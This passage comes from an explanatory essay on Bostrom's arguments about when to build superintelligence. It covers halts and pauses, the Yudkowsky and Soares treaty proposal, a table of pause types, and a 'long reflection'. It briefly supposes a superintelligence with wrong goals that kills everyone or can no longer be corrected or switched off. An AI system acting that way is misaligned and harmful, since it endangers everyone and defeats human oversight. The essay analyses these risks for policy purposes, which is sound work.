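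*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* defends speed on different grounds, arguing that we can reliably predict only short-term consequences, so society should be very reluctant to impose large, definite harms on living people for speculative benefits in the far future. This is a fair challenge to anyone who would delay AI for the sake of lives billions of years away. But if a badly designed superintelligence killed everyone in ten years, that would be a short-term consequence too. To expect cures from superintelligence is also to make a prediction about a technology that nobody has built.

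The model leaves out some outcomes that people alive today have reason to fear for themselves. It counts failure as death, although life under a permanent tyranny might be worse. Bostrom points out that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might spare people, which would make a higher chance of wrong goals tolerable. That is reassuring only if the survivors' lives would be worth living.

### Halts and pauses

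Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a long halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). As Bostrom recounts, they think that building superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. They want nations to ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Their proposed treaty has no end date, though they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, perhaps with the help of people genetically engineered for exceptional intelligence. This is also a proposal about order, since human enhancement would come before superintelligence.

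They disagree with Bostrom partly about probabilities. If the risk starts at 99 per cent and falls by only 1 per cent of its current level each year, his basic model also gives a wait of 35 years. The risk at launch would still be 69 per cent, but under the model people would launch anyway because so many of those now alive would die if they waited longer. Anyone who wants humanity to continue has a reason to keep waiting while the risk is that high.

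A halt would have dangers of its own, and Bostrom distinguishes three ways of bringing one about:

| Kind of pause | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The leading developer uses up its lead on safety work | Needs no new authority and ends when rivals catch up | May be too short to help |
| One government imposes a moratorium | Can last longer | Work may move abroad or into the military |
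| Countries agree on a prohibition | Leaves fewer places for the work to continue | May become permanent or require oppressive enforcement |

He finds the first relatively attractive, but judged in 2026 that no developer had a lead of more than a few months. He also suggests that the United States and China could agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors to check that their biggest data centres were idle.

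A pause might also make the eventual transition more abrupt. If chips and algorithms kept improving while AI training stopped, developers could make a sudden leap when it resumed, and society would have had no chance to get used to the systems in between. A pause that came too early might discredit later ones. And a temporary pause might never end, if each new group of healthy decision-makers preferred to leave the risk to the next. Bostrom assigns no probabilities to these outcomes. He weighs them against the chance that even an unsuccessful campaign for a pause would bring more money and attention to safety.

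Developers could also try to lower the present death rate without superintelligence. In keeping with differential technological development, they could concentrate on AI tools for medicine and not deploy a general system. Bostrom agrees that effective treatments for ageing would make a longer wait for superintelligence much more attractive, since fewer people would die during it. He estimates that if people expected the rate of age-related decline to fall by 90 per cent within five years, waiting 50 years would harm them less than waiting ten years does now. He doubts that such treatments would arrive quickly, because clinical trials are slow and worldwide use takes even longer.

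### Reflection before irreversible steps

Deciding what to do with AI is a separate reason to pause from making it safe. Ord's *The Precipice* proposes a "long reflection", in which humanity would first reduce existential risk to a low level, then take as long as it needed to work out what kind of future would be best before doing anything irreversible. The renewable treaties that MacAskill and Assadi want for space and digital rights have a similar purpose.

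Reflection of this kind need not cause many deaths. Once people had cured ageing, they could postpone settling other galaxies for a century and still live to see it. Doctors could use the cure while philosophers and voters were still arguing about whether to redesign human nature. The interests of present people and future generations would then conflict much less over these decisions than they do over when to build the first superintelligence.

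Launching a superintelligence may be an irreversible step. If people could still correct the machine or switch it off, they could take its medical help and leave the larger questions open. Otherwise, its builders would have settled many of those questions by launching it. A long reflection would also need some way to stop impatient groups from acting alone, and whoever had that power might decide to keep it. The ability to reverse a decision is therefore valuable even to people who disagree about how long to wait, although it would be worth little if the first serious mistake killed everyone.
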